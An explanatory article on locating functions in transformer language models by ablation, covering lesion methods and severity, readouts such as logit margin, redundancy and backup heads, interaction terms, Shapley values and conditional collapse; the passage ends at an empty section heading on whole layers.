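# Locating functions in language models by ablation, and how lesion severity changes the results

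## What it means to remove part of a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives every possible next token, a word or part of a word, a probability. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts automatically. Engineers don't decide which weights handle grammar and which hold facts. To find out, researchers can damage a trained model and see which behaviours fail. They call removing or overwriting a part *ablation*, and they call a particular ablation, specified by what they damage, where and how much, a *lesion*. The reasoning comes from neurology, where physicians have long inferred what a brain region does from the abilities patients lose when injury destroys it, such as language in aphasia.

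Ablation provides causal evidence because it is an intervention in which the experimenter runs the same model on the same prompts with and without the part. The result still depends heavily on the size of the lesion and on what the experimenter measures afterwards. A small lesion may have no measurable effect even if the model normally uses the missing part, and a large enough lesion impairs everything the model does.

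### One token's path through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design but different weights. Given the text "The keys to the old cabinet", which should continue with "are" rather than "is", the model first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Each token then has its own residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

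The first half of a layer consists of attention heads, which copy information between token positions. Each head has four weight matrices. For the token "cabinet", the query matrix turns the stream into a query, and the key matrix turns the stream of "cabinet" and of every earlier token into keys. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention that token gets; a function called softmax converts the match scores into positive shares that sum to one. The value matrix then extracts what the head will carry over from each token, and the output matrix maps the weighted total back into the stream at "cabinet". In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, a head adds

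$$\text{head}(x_i)=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_V W_O$$

to the stream of token *i*, where $a_{ij}$ is the share of attention that token *j* receives. Queries and keys settle where a head looks, values and outputs what it copies. One head might look from "cabinet" back to "keys" and copy over the fact that the subject is plural. The heads of a layer work in parallel and their outputs add up, so an experimenter can delete one without disturbing the arithmetic of its neighbours.

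The second half of the layer is the feed-forward block, which processes each token position separately. In the most widely adopted design, which *Prox* (2026) sets out under its usual name of SwiGLU, the block has three matrices:

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\big(xW_{\text{up}}\odot \text{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}})\big)\,W_{\text{down}}$$

The up and gate matrices each expand the stream into a longer list of numbers. SiLU, a smooth curve that passes through zero, pushes strongly negative gate values towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The block then multiplies the two lists entry by entry (the symbol ⊙). The entries of the product are the block's neurons, and the down matrix brings them back to the width of the stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studies five models of two to four billion weights. These models have between 234 and 1,188 heads and feed-forward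 blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

Mixture-of-experts models change only this second half. They replace the single feed-forward block with many parallel ones, called experts, and add a router that scores the experts for each token and runs only the highest-scoring few (*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, 2026). Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), has 48 layers with 128 experts each and runs 8 per layer for each token, or 384 of 6,144 in total. Processing a token uses about 3.3 billion of the model's 30.5 billion weights. Removing one expert therefore has no direct effect on tokens that the router sends to other experts. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) found that damage was easier to tie to particular experts than to particular units of an ordinary, dense model.

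After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at "cabinet" into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities. If the model handles the sentence correctly, "are" has a higher score than "is".

### The path around a missing layer

A whole layer performs two additions:

$$x' = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + \text{FFN}(x')$$

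Removing both added terms leaves $x_{\text{next}} = x$, so the stream passes through unchanged. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) removes layers this way, feeding one layer's output directly into the layer after the next. Because transformer layers add to their input, the vector for the token "cabinet" still carries everything the earlier layers added. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it. If layers replaced their input instead, silencing one would leave every later layer with nothing to work on. Even with every layer removed, the original token vector would reach the final matrix by what Elhage and colleagues call the direct path. That path can support only guesses based on the current token, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

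Ferrando and colleagues show that, leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the final logits are a sum with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original token vector. Ablating a component removes its term from the sum. It also alters the stream that later components read, so their terms may change as well. The change measured at the output combines both effects.

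### Setting parts to zero

The simplest method, zero ablation, runs the model as usual but overwrites the target with zeros. The target can be outputs or weights. Li and Subramani set the activations of chosen heads, blocks or neurons to zero, and *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) zeroes what attention heads produce just before the output matrix, at every token position. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) instead zeroed weights in each of the seven matrices described above (query, key, value, output, gate, up and down). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) observe in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero is a convenient value with no special meaning in the network. Mean, resample and optimal ablation replace the target with other values.

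The effect of zeroing a weight matrix depends on which matrix it is. With an all-zero query or key matrix, every match score is zero and softmax weights all tokens equally, so the head still copies, but it copies an average of all the tokens up to that point. With an all-zero value or output matrix, the head adds nothing. The feed-forward block also adds nothing if any one of its three matrices is zero, because their contributions are multiplied together. In a model without additive bias terms, completely zeroing the gate, up or down matrix therefore has the same effect, and only partial damage can reveal any difference in function among them. A control experiment by Roll and colleagues on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, is consistent with this. When they zeroed all the gate or up weights in the first thirteen layers, the two lesions gave identical results on every measure, with an average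 output length of 1.0. When they zeroed only 75% of the weights, the average lengths were 22.1 for the gate and 40.7 for the up matrix.

### Three meanings of severity

Researchers use "severity" for at least three quantities, and a good deal of confusion follows from that.

It can mean the share of one component's weights. Roll and colleagues multiply a weight matrix entry by entry with a random mask of zeros and ones,

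$$\widetilde{W} = W \odot M, \qquad M_{ij} = 0 \text{ with probability } s,$$

and set the severity *s* to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They do not scale up the surviving weights to make good the loss, since they want damage and not an unbiased approximation of the original matrix.

Severity can also mean the number of components ablated. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* counts attention heads. Its search procedure adds heads to the lesion one at a time until the model's output shows the intended kind of failure, then restores every head it can without losing the effect, so the experiment determines the lesion's size. Li and Subramani instead fix a proportion in advance, such as the 10% of components they estimate matter most for an example.

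Lesion severity can also mean the number of layers removed. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), for example, removes 6 or 18 layers of a small model at a time.

There is no fixed conversion between these scales. Wiping out the key matrices in the first thirteen layers of Gemma 3 1B removes 3.8 million weights, while wiping out the gate matrices in the same layers removes 103.5 million, about 27 times as many. Both lesions count as 100% severity over thirteen layers. A lesion can also be total on one scale and very small on another. Completely wiping out one of those key matrices removes some 0.3 million weights, roughly 0.03% of a one-billion-weight model.

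### What the experimenter measures

Researchers measure the effect of a lesion with a readout. The most familiar readout is task accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. The logit margin is the difference between the scores of the right and the wrong answer before they are converted to probabilities. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text and measured in nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 3 nats gives a perplexity of about 20, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

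Suppose a model must choose only between "are" and "is", and two lesions, the second larger than the first, reduce its margin.

| | Intact | Lighter lesion | Heavier lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 4 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Probability of "are" | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Loss (nats) | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| Perplexity | 1.02 | 1.37 | 2.65 |
| Choice | right | right | wrong |

The lighter lesion removes three quarters of the margin without changing accuracy. Accuracy changes only when the margin crosses zero, so a component can contribute a great deal and still appear to do nothing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) prefers the margin for this reason, since an intervention can halve it while flipping almost none of the answers. Loss can detect even smaller effects. In the language model of *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), ablating one unit changed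 next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, or about 0.1% in perplexity.

The same lesion can thus count as harmless or harmful depending on the readout. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) reports that removing deep layers disrupted the models' next-token predictions but did not affect accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), which studies compressed models, counts "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If a lesion spoils fifty answers out of a thousand and repairs fifty others, accuracy stays the same even though a tenth of the answers have flipped. The result also depends on how the model's answer is obtained. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and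 Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from two models with eight billion weights each and ran the same test in two ways, by comparing the probabilities of the listed options and by letting the models write out an answer. Comparing probabilities substantially understated how fragile the models had become. When a model writes out an answer, each token becomes input for the next, so early mistakes can spread.

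None of these numbers distinguishes one kind of failure from another. A model that repeats one phrase forever may have the same perplexity as one that writes fluent nonsense. To identify the kind of failure, Roll and colleagues gave their lesioned models twenty prompts and had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, mark each response for 21 yes-or-no symptoms, such as drifting off topic or leaving out function words. The results therefore depend on how accurately Gemini marked the responses. When a second model re-marked 300 responses for ten of the symptoms, it gave the same mark 93.6% of the time. But most symptoms are absent from most responses, so the two models would often agree by chance. Agreement beyond chance was only 0.455 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

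A detailed readout can also miss damage that a simple one detects. Removing the gate matrices of the first thirteen layers left Gemma 3 1B producing only punctuation. The marking scheme has no good category for such outputs, and 90% of them showed at least one symptom, against 97% after random damage of the same size. By symptom count, the more devastating lesion therefore looks slightly milder. Output length clearly shows that it was worse, at 1.0 against 26.5 for random damage. Using several readouts is therefore advisable, and "no effect" always means no effect on a particular readout.

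### What a claim of localisation requires

Localisation is the claim that a behaviour depends on particular components more than on others. It first requires that those components be necessary, meaning that the behaviour fails when they are removed. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish necessity from sufficiency, and neither implies the other. An experimenter tests sufficiency by restoring intact signals to a disrupted run and checking whether the behaviour returns.

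Necessity on its own proves little, since a large enough lesion anywhere will ruin any behaviour. The usual remedy is a matched random lesion, a control that damages the same number of weights or components, chosen at random. Li and Subramani build the control into their definition:

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{accuracy after random lesion}-\text{accuracy after targeted lesion}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

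If a model scores 80% intact, 70% after random damage and 30% after targeted damage, the necessity of the targeted set is 0.5. When Roll and colleagues zeroed the key matrices in the first thirteen layers of Gemma 3 1B, average output length fell from 27.4 to 2.9, while zeroing the same number of weights at random left it at 27.3. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports a smaller difference. Ablating the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical phenomenon lowered performance on it by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for a random 1%.

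Some claims fail the test. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) selected the units that responded most strongly to problems about other people's beliefs or to mathematics, and found that ablating weakly responding units sometimes did more harm. Evidently, a task does not always depend on the units that respond most strongly to it. The random control also has weaknesses. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, the results of removing six random layers varied widely because some draws included critical early ones. Removing equal numbers of weights also may not disrupt the signals inside the network equally.

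A targeted lesion can impair a task more than a random lesion does without removing anything specific to that task, because the model may need the same components for every task. Li and Subramani checked for this by ablating the components that matter for one task and testing the model on another. When they ablated whole heads and feed-forward blocks chosen by one of their two selection methods, removing a task's own components reduced performance by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's components. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. The sets for different tasks consisted largely of the same feed-forward blocks. Sets of individual neurons were far more task-specific, but they varied so much between examples of the same task that they were a poor description of the task as a whole.

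The strongest pattern is the double dissociation, in which lesion A harms task 1 and spares task 2, while lesion B harms task 2 and spares task 1. With lesion A alone, task 1 may just be more fragile and fail first under any damage, but that explanation cannot account for lesion B's reverse effect. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found the pattern in six models of 24 to 123 billion weights when they ablated the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each of 46 tasks. Ablating a language task's neurons lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. Ablating the neurons for a formal reasoning task, such as arithmetic or logic, lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.0% and on tasks outside that domain by 3.0%. Sparing is a matter of degree, and for social reasoning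 the contrast was only 7.9% against 2.0%. These lesions removed neurons, the scale at which Li and Subramani also found specificity, so whether a function counts as localised depends in part on the size of the pieces the experimenter removes.

All these tests need a lesion that causes a measurable failure. Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms when they damaged a single layer of a model with seven billion weights, but they did detect symptoms when they spread the damage over several layers.

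## Theories of why removing one part can show nothing

Removing a component may have no visible effect even if the model depends on it. The component's contribution may be too small to change the answer by itself. Another component may supply the same information. Or a later component may normally cancel part of the removed component's output, so removing that output also stops the cancellation, which offsets some of the loss. These explanations predict different results when the experimenter also removes a second component.

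The interaction term makes the comparison exact. Let $C(A)$ be the cost of removing component A, measured as the fall in the logit margin, and $C(A,B)$ the cost of removing A and B together. Then

$$I(A,B)=C(A,B)-C(A)-C(B).$$

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) points out that this term is also the amount by which the damage from removing one component changes once the other has been removed. If the term is positive, each component matters more in the other's absence. If it is negative, each matters less, and if it is zero, the two effects add.

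### Small contributions and a threshold

Take a question on which the margin would be −1 without three particular layers, each of which adds 2.

| Layers removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong |

Each removal lowers the margin by 2, whichever layer is removed first, and any two removals lower it by 4, so the interaction term is zero for every pair. Accuracy changes only at the third removal. An experimenter who looked at accuracy alone would first conclude that no layer matters, and then that the last one removed matters completely. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of both mistakes. On a real test, the questions have different margins, so accuracy falls gradually as more of the margins cross zero.

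The interaction term also depends on the readout. Suppose removing either of two layers lowers the probability by 4 percentage points and removing both lowers it by 26. The interaction is then 18 points, even though the layers' contributions to the margin simply add. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. An interaction measured in probability or accuracy can therefore come from the scale alone, so the margin is a safer measure.

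### Two sources of the same signal

Now suppose that components A and B both carry the information that a subject is plural, and that a later component adds 4 to the margin if it receives this information from either of them. Removing A or B alone doesn't change the margin, but removing both lowers it by 4, so the interaction term is 4. A finer readout doesn't help, because a single removal produces no change to detect.

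Two components can be redundant without being identical. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) gives the example of one neuron that responds to geographical terms and another that responds to political ones, both feeding a third that predicts country names. If either input alone brings the third neuron close to its maximum, removing one of them changes little on text that contains both kinds of term. The removal could have a larger effect on text about only one of the topics, so Mueller recommends testing on varied text.

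GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, is a well-documented case. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary", and three of its heads help copy that name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the margin between the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads made up for most of the loss. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

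### A later component that opposes the signal

Suppose instead that A writes +4 towards the right answer, and that a later component B reads A's signal and writes back the opposite of half of it. In the intact model the two together contribute +2. If the experimenter removes A, B has nothing left to oppose, so both contributions vanish and the cost is 2, although A had written 4. Removing B alone raises the margin by 2, a cost of −2. Removing both costs 2. The interaction term is therefore

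$$2-2-(-2)=2.$$

B is a counterweight. If it cancelled everything that A wrote, removing A would cost nothing.

Path patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe, can expose this structure because it changes A's signal along only one chosen route through the network. Blocking the direct route from A to the output lowers performance by 4, and blocking the route through B raises it by 2, whereas an ordinary ablation measures only the total effect.

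### Telling the cases apart

Measuring the margin and removing both components together can distinguish most of the explanations, but not a second active copy from a backup that stays dormant until the first component fails. To separate those two, the experimenter removes A while holding the later component B at its output from the intact model, so that B's output cannot change in response. The table gives the reduction in logits from each operation. In the dormant case, B writes 0 while A is present and 4 once A is removed.

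| | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction | Remove A, hold B fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions of 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Two active copies | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Dormant backup | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Counterweight | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Redundancy and a counterweight both produce a positive interaction, so the sign of the effect of removing B is needed to tell them apart. Gong and colleagues ran the test in the last column on GPT-2 small. After removing the three main heads, they held the eight backup heads at their outputs from the intact model, and the margin fell by a further 0.57.

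Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model. Both can have the same activation, removing either can have no effect, and the output can be equally sensitive to small changes in either. No score based only on these measurements can distinguish them. The difference appears only after the experimenter removes the component that the backup stands in for.

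For partial lesions, Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, derives a general expression. Let $C(s,t)$ be the cost of carrying out a fraction *s* of the lesion to A and a fraction *t* of the lesion to B. The interaction term for the two complete lesions is then

$$I(A,B)=\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,ds\,dt.$$

The interaction between A and B is zero if the harm from damaging A a little further does not depend on how much of B remains. Because the residual stream only adds, it cannot create an interaction by itself. Interactions arise in later operations that respond nonlinearly to their input, such as layer normalisation, the softmax in attention and the SiLU curve in feed-forward blocks. Khemais looked for a rule to predict the sign of the interaction from quantities already in the theory and found none, so experimenters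 have to measure it.

### Overdetermined causes and logic gates

Philosophers call the case of the two copies overdetermination. Ablation experiments rely on a counterfactual account of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973. On this account, an event depends on a cause if it happens when the cause does and would not happen otherwise. In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment and break it. The bottle would still have broken if either rock alone had been missing, so by this test neither rock broke it. If Suzy's rock arrives first, the case is preemption. Billy's rock then does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption.

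Preemption is easier to find in a network than simultaneous overdetermination. Backups usually compensate for only part of a loss, so removing the main component has a visible effect. The experimenter can then keep that component out and look for others that have begun to matter. With two full copies, removing either one alone has no effect, so the experimenter has no such starting point. When Mueller wrote, researchers had documented preemption in large language models but not simultaneous overdetermination, and Mueller expected components' contributions to add up more often than they duplicated one another. More recently, *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), removed attention heads in pairs and identified three that could substitute for one another.

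Mueller argues that models may encode some kinds of function more redundantly than others. Single ablations would then systematically miss the more redundant kinds, making the resulting picture of the model biased as well as incomplete. This bias would be a problem even if missing a few causes were acceptable to keep the search manageable.

Researchers who trace circuits (the sets of components and connections that produce a behaviour) describe the same structures as logic gates. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types. An OR gate works if at least one of its inputs is present, as with the two copies. An AND gate works only if all of them are present. If a two-input AND gate contributes 4 to the margin, removing either input or both lowers the margin by 4, so the interaction term is −4. An ADDER gate sums its inputs,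 like the three layers in the threshold example. A counterweight is not any of these three types.

Removing inputs one at a time reveals AND and ADDER gates but misses OR gates. The sufficiency test, applied to one input at a time, misses AND gates because restoring a single input brings the behaviour back only if the gate is an OR gate. Chen and colleagues ran both experiments and classified a connection as OR if only restoration detected it, AND if only removal did, and ADDER if both did. This avoids searching over combinations of inputs but roughly doubles the work.

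They then removed one or two connections to the same component in GPT-2 small, using the task with Mary and John. The second removal added little to the damage for AND gates but a good deal for ADDER gates. Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect, but that result follows partly from the classification, which had assigned connections to OR gates because the removal experiment missed them. A more informative comparison, with an earlier analysis of the same circuit, showed that OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, as expected of backups, while AND gates typically joined components with different functions.

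A search that maps circuits by removal alone can keep one input of an OR gate and discard the other with no loss of performance, and which one it keeps may depend on the order of the search. When Chen and colleagues repeated searches with different random seeds, circuits found by removal alone varied more than circuits found with both experiments.

### The number of combinations

Testing every combination of components would find all the redundancy, but there are far too many combinations to test. A model with 28 layers, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, has 378 pairs of layers and 3,276 triples, which are few enough to test, but it has $2^{28}$ subsets of layers, or about 268 million. Testing them all at one second each would take eight and a half years. If each layer can be intact or damaged at any of four severities, there are $5^{28}$ combinations, about $4\times10^{19}$. The 144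 heads of GPT-2 small have about $2\times10^{43}$ subsets.

Testing components only singly and in pairs can miss redundancy. If a model has three copies of a signal, removing any one or two has no effect, so every pairwise interaction is zero, and the margin drops, by 4, only when all three are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of removing a set of components equals the sum of the individual effects plus a separate interaction term for every pair, triple and larger group within the set. In this example, every term is zero except the one for the triple. Measured by accuracy, three copies can look exactly like three layers near a threshold, because in both cases the answer stays correct after one or two removals and fails after the third. The margin distinguishes them because it falls with every removal in the threshold case but stays constant until the third removal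 when there are three copies.

A larger lesion does not always do more damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated heads in GPT-2 small by replacing their outputs with those from a prompt in which no name was repeated. Ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the model while the circuit was intact, and ablating them alone lowered the margin by 1.44. After the circuit was ablated, they pushed the model towards the wrong name, so ablating them too raised the margin by 1.08.

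Researchers therefore look for ways to avoid most of the tests. *ProxySPEX* (2025) ablates a sample of subsets of 96 attention heads in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and fits a function that estimates the results for the remaining subsets. Gong and colleagues instead start from a component or group already known to matter. They measure the effect of removing each other component twice, once with the known group in place and once without it. The difference between the two effects includes all of that component's interactions with the known group, from pairs up to the largest set. This takes 284 evaluations for the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small. The method suits backups, because removing the main component usually has a measurable effect, but it cannot begin if no single removal does.

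### What the Shapley value averages away

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, assigns each component one number that takes all the combinations into account. Imagine adding components to an empty model one at a time, and recording how much the margin rises when component *i* arrives. The Shapley value of *i* is the average of that rise over every possible order of arrival. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) gives the formula for *m* components as

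$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{m!}\sum_{\pi}\left[f(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-f(P_i^{\pi})\right],$$

where $\pi$ is an order, $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of components that arrive before *i*, and *f* is here the margin with only the listed components present.

Copies A and B can be added in two orders. Whichever comes first adds 4 and the other adds nothing, so each copy adds 2 on average, which is its Shapley value. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026), which uses Shapley values to choose which heads to remove, has a shortcut that adds half of each pairwise interaction to the component's own effect. Here it gives the same result, $0+\tfrac12\cdot4=2$. The shortcut is exact for two components but ignores interactions among three or more.

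This is an improvement on single ablation, which would score both copies at zero. But the average conceals how the components work together:

| | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADDER: contributions add | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| OR: either suffices | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| AND: both necessary | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 2 |

If two components each have a Shapley value of 2, an experimenter cannot tell from those values whether removing one would eliminate none, half or all of their combined contribution to the margin. In the counterweight example, B has a Shapley value of −1 and A has a value of 3, although A writes 4 and removing it lowers the margin by 2. Calculating the exact value for one layer of a 28-layer model also still requires the results for all 268 million subsets of layers.

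### Conditional collapse

The examples so far concern one question with one right answer. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) considers networks that must process two kinds of input differently and works out when a lesion makes a network process both the same way.

Suppose a network receives tokens that are sometimes plain and sometimes in code, with a marker that indicates which. A positive margin means the network treats the token as plain, and a negative margin means it decodes the token first. On a matched pair of inputs, the intact network's margins are +5 for the plain input and −3 for the coded one, both correct. An experimenter then removes components that contributed +4 on the plain input and −4 on the coded one, so both margins become +1. The network now treats every token as plain and makes the same predictable error on every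 coded input.

According to the theorem, both inputs end up exactly at the average of their intact margins, here +1, if and only if the removed contributions are equal and opposite on the two inputs and nothing that remains distinguishes between them. The intact margins alone then determine which kind of input fails, regardless of which qualifying set of components the experimenter removed.

Another lesion might remove contributions of +7 and −1. This also erases the difference between the inputs, but it leaves both margins at −2, so the network now decodes everything and fails on plain tokens. In general, if $\bar s$ is the average intact margin, $\bar q$ the average of the removed contributions and $\Psi$ the difference between the inputs that survives the lesion, the two new margins are

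$$\bar s-\bar q+\tfrac12\Psi \quad\text{and}\quad \bar s-\bar q-\tfrac12\Psi.$$

The failure is certain to be in the direction given by the theorem whenever $|\bar s|$ is larger than $|\bar q|+\tfrac12|\Psi|$. All this assumes that contributions add and that removing one leaves the others unchanged.

Khemais trained five small four-layer transformers on a task of this kind. Each prompt listed three keys with their values, then a marker and a token that was either a key or its coded form. The network had to give the value of the key that the token stood for. Each lesion removed only the few directions along which a component's output differed between plain and coded prompts. In one network, lesioning a single attention head made it decode plain tokens as if they were coded. It gave the resulting wrong answer on 93% of plain inputs and still answered 96.3% of coded inputs correctly. When Khemais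 also lesioned the feed-forward block in the same layer, the failure reversed. The network took the token literally on 97.7% of coded inputs and answered 99.7% of plain inputs correctly.

The larger lesion contained the smaller one, yet it restored the ability the smaller one had destroyed and destroyed the ability it had spared. An experimenter who had only the result from the smaller lesion would have concluded that the head was necessary for reading plain tokens. The theory attributes the reversal to the first condition. For the larger lesion, the removed contribution averaged 6.3 logits in size, against an average intact margin of 4.2, so the removal was lopsided enough to push both inputs to the other side of zero.

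Only one of the five networks showed both failures this clearly, although Khemais also found reversals in a smaller network trained on a different task. The inequality that guarantees the predicted direction held for just 10.0% of the combinations of lesion and input pair, while the predicted collapse occurred in 44.5%. The larger the interaction, the less accurately the additive model predicted the damaged network's answers, with a rank correlation of −0.83 across 39 lesions. Khemais found no clear cut-off below which the predictions could be trusted, since the one suggested by the first 14 lesions disappeared when the other 25 were tested.

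The theory also shows how removing a component can leave the answer unchanged even though replacing its signal flips it. Suppose a negative margin gives the right answer, and an input has a margin of −1, with two components contributing −0.5 each. On the matched input, each contributes +1. Removing one component leaves the margin at −0.5, so the answer stays right. Replacing its signal with the one from the matched input shifts the margin by 1.5, to +0.5, and flips the answer. Replacement has a larger effect here because it removes the component's original contribution and also adds its contribution from the matched input. The two experiments can therefore give different results without any backup or repair in the network.

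In the companion paper on interactions between layers, Khemais tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using five pairs of sentences in which two named people swap the roles of giver and receiver. For each pair, a search picked six components that carried the difference, and Khemais set them all to zero. The difference between the two margins, which complete collapse would have reduced to zero, shrank to between 17% and 40% of its original size in four pairs and to 76% in the fifth.

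## Experiments that remove one component at a time

In the most common ablation experiment, a sweep, the experimenter scores the intact model on a task, then removes each component in turn, scores the model without it, and restores it. The result is the change in score from removing each component. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this procedure to attention heads and defines a task-specific head as one whose removal substantially lowers accuracy on one task but has little effect on unrelated tasks. Identifying such a head therefore requires sweeps on more than one task.

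In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads each, removing one component at a time takes 32 tests for the layers or 1,024 for the heads, whereas testing every combination of layers would take billions.

### Attention heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed one attention head at a time from two early transformers by setting the head's output to zero. The first model translated English into French, using an encoder to read the English and a decoder to write the French. The second was BERT, a Google model, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. The intact translation model scored 36.05, and removing any one of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder changed this by at most 0.53. Only 8 of the changes were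 statistically significant, and 4 of those were improvements.

Michel and colleagues also reduced whole layers to their single best head. One head was enough for most layers, but translation quality fell by 13.56 BLEU when they did this to the last layer of the attention that connects the decoder to the source sentence. They described most heads as "redundant given the rest of the model", meaning that a head could be spared while the others remained. When they removed heads cumulatively, performance began to drop sharply after about 20% of the heads were gone in the translation model and 40% in BERT.

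In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian translation model, which lowered its score by only 0.15 BLEU. But they continued to train the encoder while removing its heads, so the remaining heads could adapt, which an ordinary ablation doesn't allow. Their result therefore shows that a model can learn to work with few heads, but it doesn't measure how many the original model was using.

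Before pruning, Voita and colleagues had identified heads that nearly always attended to a neighbouring word, heads that linked words in a grammatical relation such as verb and subject, and one head in the first layer that attended to the rarest words in a sentence. The positional and grammatical heads were pruned last. When only 17 heads remained, they still covered all of these functions.

Later work confirms that removing a single head usually makes little difference. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) removed heads one by one from models that process images and text, and found no significant change in the logits for most samples. Even heads whose attention patterns fit a known mechanism can be dispensable. Induction heads continue a repeated sequence by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and attending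 to the token after it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five clearest induction heads of each model together. This never abolished the ability, and the share of the gain it destroyed ranged across models from 63.7% to 3.6% (in GPT-2-large).

Some individual heads matter a great deal, however. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first 18 layers and kept only one attention head in each of the last two of those layers. The reduced model scored 66.3% on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Removing either of the two heads lowered this to about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The average score on six other tests of knowledge and common sense stayed at 39%.

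One head condenses each answer option into a summary at the option's last token, and the other uses these summaries to find the letter of the right option. The six other tests don't require a letter, because they compare the probabilities of complete answers. The fall in MMLU accuracy therefore evidently reflects a failure to find the letter, rather than a loss of the knowledge that MMLU tests. It also occurred in a model that had already lost the other 31 heads in each of the two layers, along with every later layer, and some of those parts might have served as backups. The experiment therefore shows that each head was necessary in the reduced model, but not that either is necessary in the complete one.

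### Whole layers

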